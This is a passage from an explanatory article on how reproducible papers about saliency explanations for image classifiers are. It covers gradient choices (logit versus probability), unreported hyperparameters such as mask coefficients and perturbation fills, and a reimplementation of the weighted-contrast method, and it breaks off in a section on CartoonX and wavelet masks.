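# Reproducibility of papers on saliency explanations: missing gradient details, unreported settings and subjective evaluation

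## What a saliency explanation is and what it means to reproduce one

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that scores how much each pixel or region mattered to the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An explanation method is the procedure that produces such a map. People use the maps mainly to check whether a classifier is right for the wrong reasons. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network trained to detect cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre adds a small timestamp to the corner of its images, so the network can score well by detecting the timestamp. A heatmap that highlights the corner would expose the problem, if the heatmap is correct.

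### From pixels to a heatmap

An image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of them. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and the last layer gives one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

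$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Suppose the logits are 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car". Softmax gives the dog a probability of 0.67. If the cat's logit drops to −1, the dog's probability rises to 0.84, even though its logit is still 2. A heatmap can explain either the logit or the probability, and the two heatmaps can differ.

The plain gradient method comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their argument starts with a simpler model. If a class score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how important its pixel was. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the input gradient:

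$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The input gradient measures how fast the chosen output changes when each input value changes slightly. Back-propagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes all 150,528 values of the gradient in a single pass from the output back to the pixels.

To turn those values into a heatmap, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign of each value, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image. A second team that kept the signs, summed over the colours, or skipped the crops would get a different picture from the same network and could fairly give it the same name. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes later variants that multiply the gradient by the input, average gradients over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad),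 or add gradients up along a path from a baseline such as a black image (Integrated Gradients). These variants involve more choices, so a description of SmoothGrad needs a noise level and a number of copies, and a description of Integrated Gradients needs a baseline.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced and supported partly with human studies, works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter leaves behind a grid of responses, a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM normally takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where the patterns resemble object parts and still have a position. For each feature map $A^k$ it computes the gradient of the class logit $y^c$ with respect to every cell of the map, and averages over the $Z$ cells:

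$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The result is a single weight for the whole map. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together, and cuts negative values to zero, which is what the function ReLU does:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues justify cutting the negative cells by arguing that these probably belong to other classes. Without the cut, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. For VGG-16, a standard network of the time, the heatmap has only 14 by 14 cells. Each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image, so software has to enlarge the map to lay it over the image.

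### Masking the input

A second family of methods alters the image and measures how the output changes. In an early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus covered portions of the image and recorded the classifier's output. If covering a region lowers the score for a class, the region mattered for that class.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the single covering patch with thousands of random masks. A mask is a set of values between 0 and 1 that says how much of each part of the input to keep. RISE draws a grid of 7 by 7 zeros and ones at equal odds, enlarges it to slightly more than image size with soft edges, crops it at a random offset and multiplies the image by it. It then runs the classifier on each masked copy and averages the masks, weighting each by the score that its copy received:

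$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

In this formula $\lambda$ is a pixel, $M_i$ is one of $N$ masks, $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $f$ is the classifier's score for the class. A pixel is bright if the score tended to be high when the pixel was visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, a deeper network, and report choosing these numbers empirically. Other methods in the family learn one mask per image, using gradients to adjust it until it has the largest effect on the output, or until it preserves the class score while showing as little of the image as possible.

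The grid size and the number of masks are hyperparameters, which are settings that the researcher chooses and the model does not learn from data. Changing them can change the explanation, just as the same dough bakes differently at 160 and 220 degrees.

Learned masks usually need a regularisation coefficient, a hyperparameter that sets how much weight a penalty term gets relative to the main term of the objective. If the penalty grows with the area the mask keeps, a higher coefficient shrinks the highlighted region.

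Saliency papers have left out coefficients since the beginning. Besides their heatmaps, Simonyan and colleagues generated artificial images that each represent a whole class, by searching for the image $I$ that maximises $S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2$. The second term penalises large pixel values. The paper calls $\lambda$ the regularisation parameter but doesn't give its value, so anyone reproducing the images has to guess it.

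### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. The two qualities are largely unrelated. Their paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, is about language models, but image researchers also use its terms. They hold that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

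Their thought experiment shows that an explanation can help users even when it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. In it, a text classifier's heatmap marks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers with odd-looking heatmaps and so make better decisions.

Images raise the same problem. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road underneath it. A heatmap that marks the road is then correct, and a test that rewards heatmaps for staying inside the outline of the car marks it down. To avoid human judgement they proposed two automatic scores. The deletion score works like this:

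1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the saliency map.
3. Set the top batch of pixels to zero, run the classifier again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat with the next batch until no pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and take the area under the curve. A low area means that the probability collapsed early, which counts in favour of the map.

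The insertion score instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in order of importance, and takes the area under the rising curve, where higher is better. On ResNet-50 in 2018, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677.

These scores have hyperparameters too. Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion because pixels on a blank canvas can form misleading shapes, such as an oval patch that might pass for a balloon. They used a constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured the effect of such choices in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using heatmaps for a breast MRI classifier on 116 test samples. When they painted removed patches black, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.347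 and a random ordering of patches had 0.355, so Grad-CAM looked barely better than chance. When they instead removed the patches inside the network's own computation, Grad-CAM had 0.336 and the random ordering had 0.512. The order of the two best methods also changed with the fill, but the margins were within the confidence intervals, so the smaller gap between Grad-CAM and random with black patches is the more solid finding. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of perturbation in its evaluation because this choice can affect the scores.

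Measures of faithfulness can also contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three. The first tests whether the marked features are enough to support the prediction, the second whether the prediction suffers without them, and the third whether the importance scores predict how the output changes when the input does. The paper shows that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. It concludes that "faithful" is an incompletely specified requirement, and that anyone who picks a measure has to justify it by how the explanation will be used. A report of better faithfulness therefore means little unless it names the measure and its settings.

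### No correct heatmap to compare with

A team that reproduces a classifier can measure its accuracy on labelled test images. If the original paper reports 76% and the copy gets 61%, the team knows to look for a bug. A team that reproduces an explanation method usually has no comparable check. If its heatmap is blotchier than the published one, the cause may be a mistake, a different noise level or a different image. The 2017 paper that introduced SmoothGrad relied on visual comparisons and acknowledged, in a passage that Chaszczewicz quotes, that "there is no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation of sensitivity maps". Anyone reproducing such a method therefore depends almost entirely on its written specification.

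Researchers can build a dataset for which the correct explanation is known. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered only the images with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark. A network could beat chance on this data only by using the alteration, so a correct heatmap had to put nearly all its weight in the altered area. Of 100 networks, 70 reached over 95% accuracy. The researchers tested five explanation methods on those 70, including the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, and none passed consistently. The best, SHAP, put on average 69% of its weight in areas that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would put 40%. This is a poor result for the methods in use around 2021, but it comes from one architecture and artificial data, and it can't be used to establish whether a particular heatmap of an ordinary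 photograph is correct.

### Three ways to repeat a result

Researchers use the terms for reproduction inconsistently. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reserves "replicable" for work that holds up on different data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) uses "replicability" for a different team with different code, different data or both. It is easier to describe what the second team did than to choose between these definitions.

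A rerun repeats the experiment with the paper's original code. If it fails, the likely causes are a changed software library, an unrecorded random seed, or published numbers that came from another version of the code, so the idea may still be sound. A successful rerun is weaker evidence than it seems because it repeats any mistakes in the code.

Reimplementing a method means writing new code for it from the paper's description. This is the only option for some papers. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes a scale whose lowest level, "R1 Description", covers work that shares only the text. When a reimplementation fails to reproduce a result, the cause is harder to identify, because the description may omit something, the second team may have made a mistake, or the original result may have depended on a quirk of the original code. Professional libraries can also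 disagree. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) compares five methods across software packages on one network trained on heart recordings. Four gave identical explanations once the parameters matched, but Integrated Gradients gave noticeably different ones, though both packages offer it under the same name.

The remaining option is to test the claim on new models or new data. If the team has already matched the original result in the original setting, a failure in the new test means the claim was narrower than the paper suggested. Otherwise, the failure could also come from a mistake in the team's reproduction.

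Many attempts by a second team to reproduce papers on explanation methods came out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. According to *MLRC 2026*, an announcement by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Joelle Pineau launched the challenge in 2018 as an invitation to pick a published paper, try to reproduce it and report what happened. The early reports appeared in ReScience C, a peer-reviewed journal that publishes replications of computational research with their code. Since 2023 the challenge has published through the journal TMLR, and in 2026 it became an official NeurIPS track. In a typical round, described by Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues (2023) in *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022*, 45 of 74 submissions were accepted, and most participants were students doing the work for a course. Teams could test all or some of a paper's central claims and reuse the original code,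 so a single report often mixes a rerun with new experiments. Because teams chose their own papers and editors chose among the reports, the collection cannot show what share of explanation papers fails to reproduce.

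## Class-contrastive back-propagation: which gradient was taken

"The gradient of the class score" can mean the gradient of the class's logit or of its probability after softmax. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argued that researchers confuse the two, and that only the probability's gradient explains why a classifier chose one class over the others. They published the paper without code. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, reimplemented the method and repeated some of the experiments.

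### Logit gradient and probability gradient

Wang and Wang open with a photograph of a seabird that their classifier gives a probability of 0.731 of being a northern fulmar and 0.221 of being a black-footed albatross. Ordinary Grad-CAM, which starts from the logit, highlights the bird for both species. Wang and Wang then blurred the pixels that the albatross heatmap marked as evidence against "albatross". If the heatmap had captured what separates the two species, the albatross's probability should have risen, but it fell below 0.05. Blurring based on their own heatmap raised it to 0.835. This is a single picture, picked by the people proposing the method, but the reason is general. A wing or a beak raises both logits, so a heatmap of one logit marks it as important for both birds.

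The difference follows from the softmax formula. Write $y_s$ for the logit of class $s$, $p_s$ for its probability, $t$ for the target class (the one to explain) and $x$ for any input value. Raising the target's logit raises both the numerator and the denominator of its probability, and raising a rival's logit raises only the denominator:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial y_t} = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial y_s} = -p_t\,p_s \quad (s \neq t)$$

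A pixel acts on the probability through all the logits at once, so the chain rule adds up their effects. Taking out the common factor gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t(1-p_t)\left[\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x} - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x}\right], \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

Each weight $\alpha_s$ is a rival class's share of the probability not assigned to the target, so the weights sum to one. The factor in front of the bracket is the same for every pixel, so it scales the heatmap without changing its pattern. The bracket is the target's gradient minus a weighted average of its rivals' gradients. Wang and Wang propose this method under the name weighted contrast.

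Take again the classifier with logits of 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car", and so probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With "dog" as the target, the cat has a weight of 0.731, the car has 0.269, and the factor in front is 0.223. Three pixels then come out as follows:

| Pixel | Gradients of the dog, cat and car logits | Score on the dog's logit | Score on the dog's probability |
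|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.060 |
| B | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.111 |
| C | 1, 2, 0 | 1 | −0.103 |

The gradient of the dog logit is larger at pixel A than at pixel B, but the gradient of the dog probability is smaller at A, because brightening A raises the cat logit as much as the dog logit. A heatmap of the logit gradient shows pixel C as equally important as A, even though brightening C makes the dog less likely.

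Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two networks could give identical probabilities around an image, and so identical probability heatmaps, but completely different logit heatmaps. This is possible because a pixel that raises every logit by the same amount changes no probability. Training does little to prevent it, since the usual loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities. They present this as a mathematical possibility and don't show it in two trained networks. They generally prefer the gradient of the probability, but make an exception for Grad-CAM, where that gradient shrinks towards zero when the classifier is nearly certain.

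The identity also holds for Grad-CAM, because averaging gradients and multiplying them by feature maps are linear steps. It applies only to the heatmap before the final step sets negative values to zero. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives the same result independently of the network layer. One intermediate line of that proof has the wrong sign, but the final formula is correct.

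In practice, a single backward pass from the probability is enough, without computing a separate gradient for each of 200 bird species and combining them. Eriksson and colleagues missed this on their first readings, which they attribute to the paper presenting weighted contrast as new. They point out that people had back-propagated from the probability before, and they think the paper's value is in explaining what that does.

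Programs that implement the same method can take different gradients. PyTorch, a programming library, usually supplies classifiers without the softmax step. Wang and Wang warn that the explanation tools Captum and TorchRay can therefore explain the logit even with methods designed for the probability. Lerma and Lucas found the reverse in some implementations of Grad-CAM, which use the probability although the method's definition uses the logit.

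### Other choices that "gradient" leaves open

Even if a paper names the score, a second team still has to decide what to do with negative values. Grad-CAM normally sets them to zero at the end, but Wang and Wang leave that step out because they read the negative areas as evidence for other classes. It also matters when the values are set to zero. If a cell has −1 on the target's heatmap and −3 on its only rival's, the difference is 2, which counts as evidence for the target. Setting negative values to zero in both heatmaps before subtracting gives 0. Cai argues for doing this only once, after adding up the feature maps, whereas variants such as LayerCAM also do it earlier.

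Another option is to take absolute values, which merges evidence for a class with evidence against it. Pixels B and C in the example would then look almost equally important for the dog. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of absolute values in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, using networks they had trained to switch to a chosen class whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image. The trigger causes the switch, so a good heatmap should mark it. The three pixel-level gradient methods in the test, including SmoothGrad, did better with absolute values on all three datasets, while Grad-CAM hardly changed. Absolute values are still unsuitable for a contrastive heatmap, which needs the sign.

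A colour image has three gradients per pixel, but a heatmap shows only one value per pixel. For example, one pixel might have gradients of 0.6, −0.6 and 0.1 for red, green and blue, and another might have 0.3 for each. The first pixel ranks higher if the heatmap uses the largest absolute value (0.6 to 0.3), but the second ranks higher if it uses the sum (0.9 to 0.1).

For methods that work on feature maps, the choice of layer sets the heatmap's resolution. Wang and Wang used the feature maps just before VGG-16's last pooling step, which give a heatmap of 14 by 14 cells; those just after it would give 7 by 7. Methods also differ in whether they average the gradient over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does, or multiply gradient and feature map cell by cell. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that averaging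 can make Grad-CAM highlight places the network did not use. They prove that the cell-by-cell version, HiResCAM, marks the locations that raise the class score, provided the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the heatmap comes from the last convolutional layer. VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, so the proof doesn't cover it. Wang and Wang's second method, Linear Approximation, does the same cell-by-cell multiplication under a different name.

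The plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided back-propagation differ only in how they pass signals back through a ReLU, as Draelos and Carin note. The plain gradient blocks the signal at any unit that the ReLU set to zero in the forward pass. DeconvNet instead blocks negative signals in the backward pass, and guided back-propagation applies both rules. Draelos and Carin also cite work which found that DeconvNet and guided back-propagation partly reconstruct the input image, so a crisp outline in a heatmap from either method may come from the image and reveal little about the classifier.

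The last step, colour scaling, is easy to overlook. Suppose a heatmap has values from −1 to 3 and is drawn in blue, white and red. If the scale is centred on zero, white means zero and blue means evidence against the class. If the software instead stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest, white represents 1, and every cell between 0 and 1 turns blue even though it counts mildly in favour of the class.

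### What the second team had to find out

In their first experiment, Wang and Wang tested each explanation by raising or lowering every pixel value slightly, following the explanation's sign, and recording changes in the target's logit, its probability and the classifier's accuracy. They did this for nine networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Besides the logit gradient and weighted contrast, they tested mean contrast, which subtracts the plain average of the rivals' gradients, and max contrast, which subtracts only the strongest rival's gradient.

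The paper gives the largest permitted change per pixel as 0.001, but Eriksson and colleagues contacted the authors and learned that the real value was 0.003. On a scale from 0 to 1 with 256 brightness levels, this raises the limit from about a quarter of a level to about three quarters.

The equations for the pixel changes were wrong as well. The step meant to keep each pixel within the limit $\epsilon$ of its original value $x$ appears in print as

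$$\mathrm{clamp}\big(x^{n+1},\ \min(x-\epsilon, 0),\ \max(x+\epsilon, 1)\big)$$

where "clamp" forces the first value to lie between the other two. For a pixel at 0.5 the printed bounds are 0 and 1, so they do not restrict it at all. The correction swaps the minimum and the maximum:

$$\mathrm{clamp}\big(x^{n+1},\ \max(x^0-\epsilon, 0),\ \min(x^0+\epsilon, 1)\big)$$

This error probably does little harm. The procedure divides $\epsilon$ into equal steps, so their total cannot exceed $\epsilon$ even without a clamp, and the printed version only lets very dark or very bright pixels fall slightly outside the valid range. An indexing error in the other equation matters more. As printed, that equation computes the explanation on the original image at every step, so the direction never changes. Ten steps, each a tenth of the size, would then equal one full step, and the paper's comparison of 1,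 2 and 10 steps would be pointless. The corrected equation recomputes the explanation on the altered image at each step.

With these repairs, the results matched the original pattern. Weighted contrast and max contrast raised the probability and the accuracy, while the logit gradient and mean contrast raised the logit. The exact figures differed somewhat, and Eriksson and colleagues suspect that PyTorch's newer default weights for the networks caused the difference.

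The other experiments use photographs of closely related classes, such as the 200 bird species of the CUB-200 dataset, and a VGG-16 network trained further on them. Wang and Wang didn't say that their VGG-16 included batch normalisation, extra layers that rescale the values passing through the network. Eriksson and colleagues learned this from a partial code repository they found online, which also helped them choose training settings. In the checklist that NeurIPS attaches to its papers, Wang and Wang had answered "No" to supplying code, specifying all training details and reporting error bars. They explain that their main table covers all the samples and so involves no uncertainty. That is true for one trained network, but a second team has to train its own, and another training run will give different numbers.

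The reproduction by Eriksson and colleagues also contains an error, because it prints mean contrast as the target's gradient minus the sum of all the other gradients. Their prose describes an average, and Wang and Wang's formula includes the missing factor $1/(c-1)$, where $c$ is the number of classes. With 200 classes, anyone who follows the printed formula subtracts 199 times as much as intended. The mistake is probably confined to the printed formula, since the team reports that mean contrast looks almost the same as the ordinary heatmap and attributes this to the "tiny scaling factor".

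### The blurring results

For the blurring test, both teams chose images on which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They made a heatmap for one of the top two classes, kept only the pixels with positive values sharp or only those with negative values, and blurred the rest. The measure is the class's relative probability, its share when only the top two classes count:

$$\bar p_{t_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{y_{t_i}}}{e^{y_{t_1}}+e^{y_{t_2}}}\right]$$

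It should rise when the positive pixels stay sharp and fall when the negative ones do. These are the results for Grad-CAM on CUB-200 with Gaussian blur:

| Pixels left sharp | Gradient taken from | Top class, original | Top class, repeat | Second class, original | Second class, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | (no heatmap) | 0.710 | 0.712 | 0.290 | 0.288 |
| Positive | logit | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.406 | 0.461 |
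| Positive | probability | 0.845 | 0.858 | 0.776 | 0.759 |
| Negative | logit | 0.440 | 0.428 | 0.418 | 0.402 |
| Negative | probability | 0.248 | 0.271 | 0.137 | 0.199 |

The difference between the two heatmaps is clearest for the second class. With the logit heatmap, that class's share rose whether the positive or the negative pixels stayed sharp, and in the original experiment the negative ones raised it slightly more. The logit heatmap therefore hardly separated evidence for the second class from evidence against it, while the probability heatmap did separate them in both teams' experiments. The pattern was the same when the removed pixels were filled with zeros or the average colour instead of being blurred.

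The two columns come from slightly different procedures. Eriksson and colleagues blurred equal numbers of pixels for both kinds of heatmap, so that neither could score better by marking a larger area. Wang and Wang had suggested this check in an appendix but did not use it for their main table. The advantage of the probability therefore doesn't come from marking a larger area. However, with Linear Approximation taken from the logit, keeping the positive pixels raised the value for the top class from 0.710 to 0.753 in the original and lowered it from 0.712 to 0.695 in the repeat. The ordinary method looks worse under equal blurring, though the different networks could also explain that.

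Eriksson and colleagues repeated this test on one of the original five datasets with one of the two networks. They also tested Wang and Wang's claim that the method applies easily to other back-propagation methods. XGradCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, behaved much like the original. FullGrad, which also counts the contribution of the network's bias terms, gave entirely negative heatmaps until the team rescaled them. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, most Grad-CAM heatmaps made no sense with either gradient. A method designed for transformers gave better heatmaps, but only a handful of pictures support this. The claim holds for methods close to Grad-CAM but is doubtful for others.

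### Heatmaps that did not look alike

The heatmaps were the only part of the original paper that Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce. Theirs had much larger negative areas than the published ones. Wang and Wang claim in an appendix that ordinary heatmaps have much larger positive than negative areas, but the ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps that Eriksson and colleagues show are mostly negative.

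The team suspects that the difference comes from how the heatmaps were drawn, but nobody can check because the paper does not describe its procedure. In their own report, they describe enlarging the heatmap with bilinear interpolation, centring the colour scale on zero, using Matplotlib's blue-white-red colours and laying the result over the photograph at half opacity. Some of the difference may also come from the networks. The team had to use different photographs because, in their network, the original ones no longer had a second class above the threshold, so the two classifiers evidently disagreed about those birds.

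The reproduction matched the original heatmaps in part. Logit heatmaps for the top two classes looked alike, and probability heatmaps looked nearly complementary. The large areas of the wrong colour still matter, because a mostly red heatmap and a mostly blue one will give users different ideas of what the classifier relied on.

### When one class dominates

Wang and Wang ran the blurring test only on images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. When Eriksson and colleagues ran it on images where that probability was below 0.1, most of the probability heatmap's advantage over the logit heatmap disappeared. Keeping the positive pixels lowered the top class's probability from 0.985 to 0.981 with the logit heatmap and to 0.979 with the probability heatmap. The two heatmaps still differed when the negative pixels were kept, at 0.442 for the logit heatmap and 0.351 for the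 probability heatmap.

The weights on the other classes sum to one however small their probabilities are, so high confidence alone doesn't explain this. If the target class has a probability of 0.985 and another class has 0.01, that class still gets two thirds of the weight. But Eriksson and colleagues observe that in such images the second class's probability is often below 0.001 and close to the third's. The weight then spreads over many classes whose heatmaps partly cancel. They also found that explanations grow stronger with the logit, so a dominant class's gradient is around three to four times as strong as the others. Subtracting the weak average of the other heatmaps therefore leaves the target's heatmap almost unchanged.

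A second problem is that the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ shrinks the gradient as the probability approaches 1. The factor is 0.223 in the dog example and about 0.001 at a probability of 0.999. Rescaling the colours hides this shrinkage until the numbers become too small to compute reliably. In Cai's example, a network recognised an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The logit heatmap highlighted the animal, but the probability heatmap did not. Cai proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability, which approaches the ordinary heatmap as the contrast fades.

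*DiffGradCAM* (2025) explains the difference between the target's logit and a summary of the other logits, which can be their mean, their maximum or their log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. With the last of these the quantity to explain is

$$y_t - \log\sum_{s\neq t} e^{y_s}$$

and its gradient is exactly the bracket in Wang and Wang's identity, without the factor that fades. The pattern is the one they proposed in 2022, under another name and in a numerically safer form. *CASE* (2025) takes a different route. It looks up which classes the network most often confuses with the target on a validation set, averages their gradients, and removes from the target's gradient the part that points in the same direction. The rivals then depend on the class and not on the image, and a team repeating the method needs to know the validation set and how many rivals to include.

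### Scoring by probability

Eriksson and colleagues raise an objection to the original evaluation: all its evidence that weighted contrast is better uses the class probability, and a method built from the gradient of $p_t$ should obviously do well at changing $p_t$. For the first experiment this is close to a theorem. If no pixel may move by more than a small $\epsilon$, the probability changes by approximately

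$$\sum_i \Delta_i\,\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad |\Delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

and the sum is largest when every change $\Delta_i$ has the same sign as its derivative. Weighted contrast supplies exactly those signs. By the same argument the logit gradient is the best guide for raising the logit. That both teams found this pattern confirms that their code works, but it says little about which heatmap is the better explanation.

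The blurring test is stronger evidence because the probability heatmap could have failed it. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and blurring half a picture is a large one. However, the test's score is a relative probability, which suits a method that contrasts the top classes with each other.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the score used for evaluation determines which gradient does better. They made heatmaps from logits and from probabilities for nine methods, and judged each by the change in the logits and again by the change in the probabilities. Within each dataset, the same gradient did better for a given method under both scores, so the objection has less force in their test. Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better with probabilities, methods that add up gradients along a path did better with logits, and the results for plain gradients fluctuated. The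 gap also narrowed as the number of classes grew, whereas Wang and Wang had argued that using a single logit loses more information when there are more classes. Yang and colleagues used only three datasets, which differ in much besides their number of classes, so that disagreement remains open.

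## CartoonX and learned masks: the coefficient that sets the size of the explanation

A gradient heatmap gives every pixel a value, and readers decide which values are high enough to count. In methods that learn a mask, the coefficient on the mask's size determines how much of the image counts. If a paper doesn't report this coefficient, a team trying to reproduce the results doesn't know how large the explanation should be.

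### Meaningful perturbation

Zeiler and Fergus covered an image one patch at a time. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead used gradient descent to find which parts to delete. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, describe two versions of this search. One deletes as little as possible to make the class score drop sharply, and the other deletes as much as possible while leaving the score nearly unchanged.

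The first version looks for the mask $m$ that solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\; f_c\big(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot v\big)+\lambda_1\|1-m\|_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f_c$ is the class score, and $v$ is the constant colour, noise or blurred copy of the image that fills the deleted parts. The first term falls as the mask deletes evidence for the class. The second term adds up how much the mask deletes, so $\lambda_1$ sets the penalty per deleted pixel. The third term penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. Its coefficient $\lambda_2$ sets the overall strength of this penalty, and $\beta$ sets how much more it penalises an abrupt jump than a gradual change. The deleted region is used as the heatmap.

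The smoothness term is meant to stop gradient descent from sharply lowering the network's score with scattered pixels that don't cover any recognisable part of an object.

### Four pixels and a price

Suppose an image has four pixels that contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 to a linear class score. The intact score is 0.95, and deleting a pixel removes its contribution. Leaving smoothness aside, deleting a pixel lowers the first term by its contribution and raises the second by $\lambda$. The search therefore highlights a pixel exactly when its contribution exceeds $\lambda$:

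| $\lambda$ | Pixels highlighted | Score left | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

All three masks are correct for their coefficient, but one implies that half of the image mattered and another that all of it did. A second team that knows the formula but not $\lambda$ can't tell which mask to expect, however good its optimiser is.

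A paper that reports $\lambda$ also needs to make the scale of the score clear. If one team used the logit and the other the probability, every contribution might be ten times as large, and $\lambda = 0.2$ would then highlight all four pixels. It would highlight only one if every contribution were half as large.

The smoothness coefficient $\lambda_2$ also changes the size of the explanation. In this example, the same pixels form a row in the order 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.05. The penalty is 0.18 for each highlighted pixel and $\lambda_2$ for each switch between a highlighted pixel and an unhighlighted neighbour. With $\lambda_2 = 0$, the search highlights the first and third pixels. With 0.1 it also highlights the second, and with 0.2 it highlights the whole row.

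In these examples a lower coefficient only adds pixels, but in a real network it can replace them, because the effect of one region depends on what else is visible. Imagine a classifier that gives "car" a score of 0 unless at least one of two wheels is visible. With a wheel visible, the score is 0.8 if the bonnet is visible too and 0.3 if it isn't. At a coefficient of 0.4 per deleted part, deleting only the bonnet gives the lowest total of score and penalty. At 0.2, deleting both wheels and leaving the bonnet does. Two teams using these coefficients would publish heatmaps that don't overlap.

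The explanation also depends on which version of the search is used. With a coefficient of 0.2, the version that deletes as little as possible highlights the two wheels, while the version that keeps as little as possible highlights the bonnet and one wheel, and the objective doesn't determine which wheel. Later experiments measured how much settings like these change the heatmaps of real classifiers.

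### CartoonX: a mask over wavelet coefficients

CartoonX, proposed by Kolek and colleagues in 2022, keeps as little of the image as possible while trying to preserve the model's output. It belongs to a family of methods called rate-distortion explanations, named after the branch of mathematics that studies lossy compression. Earlier methods in this family applied the mask to pixels, which often produced a speckled picture, while CartoonX applies it to wavelet coefficients.

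A wavelet transform rewrites an image as averages and differences at several scales. For a row of four pixels with brightness 8, 8, 2 and 4, the simplest wavelet, called Haar, pairs up neighbours and records each pair's average (8 and 3) and half the difference within it (0 and −1). It then treats the two averages the same way, which gives 5.5 and 2.5. The coefficients 5.5, 2.5, 0 and −1 contain the same information as the original pixels. If a mask sets the −1 to zero, the row becomes 8, 8, 3, 3, which removes the small variation on the right but keeps the large step in the middle. Setting the 2.5 to zero instead removes that step and gives 5.5, 5.5, 4.5, 6.5.

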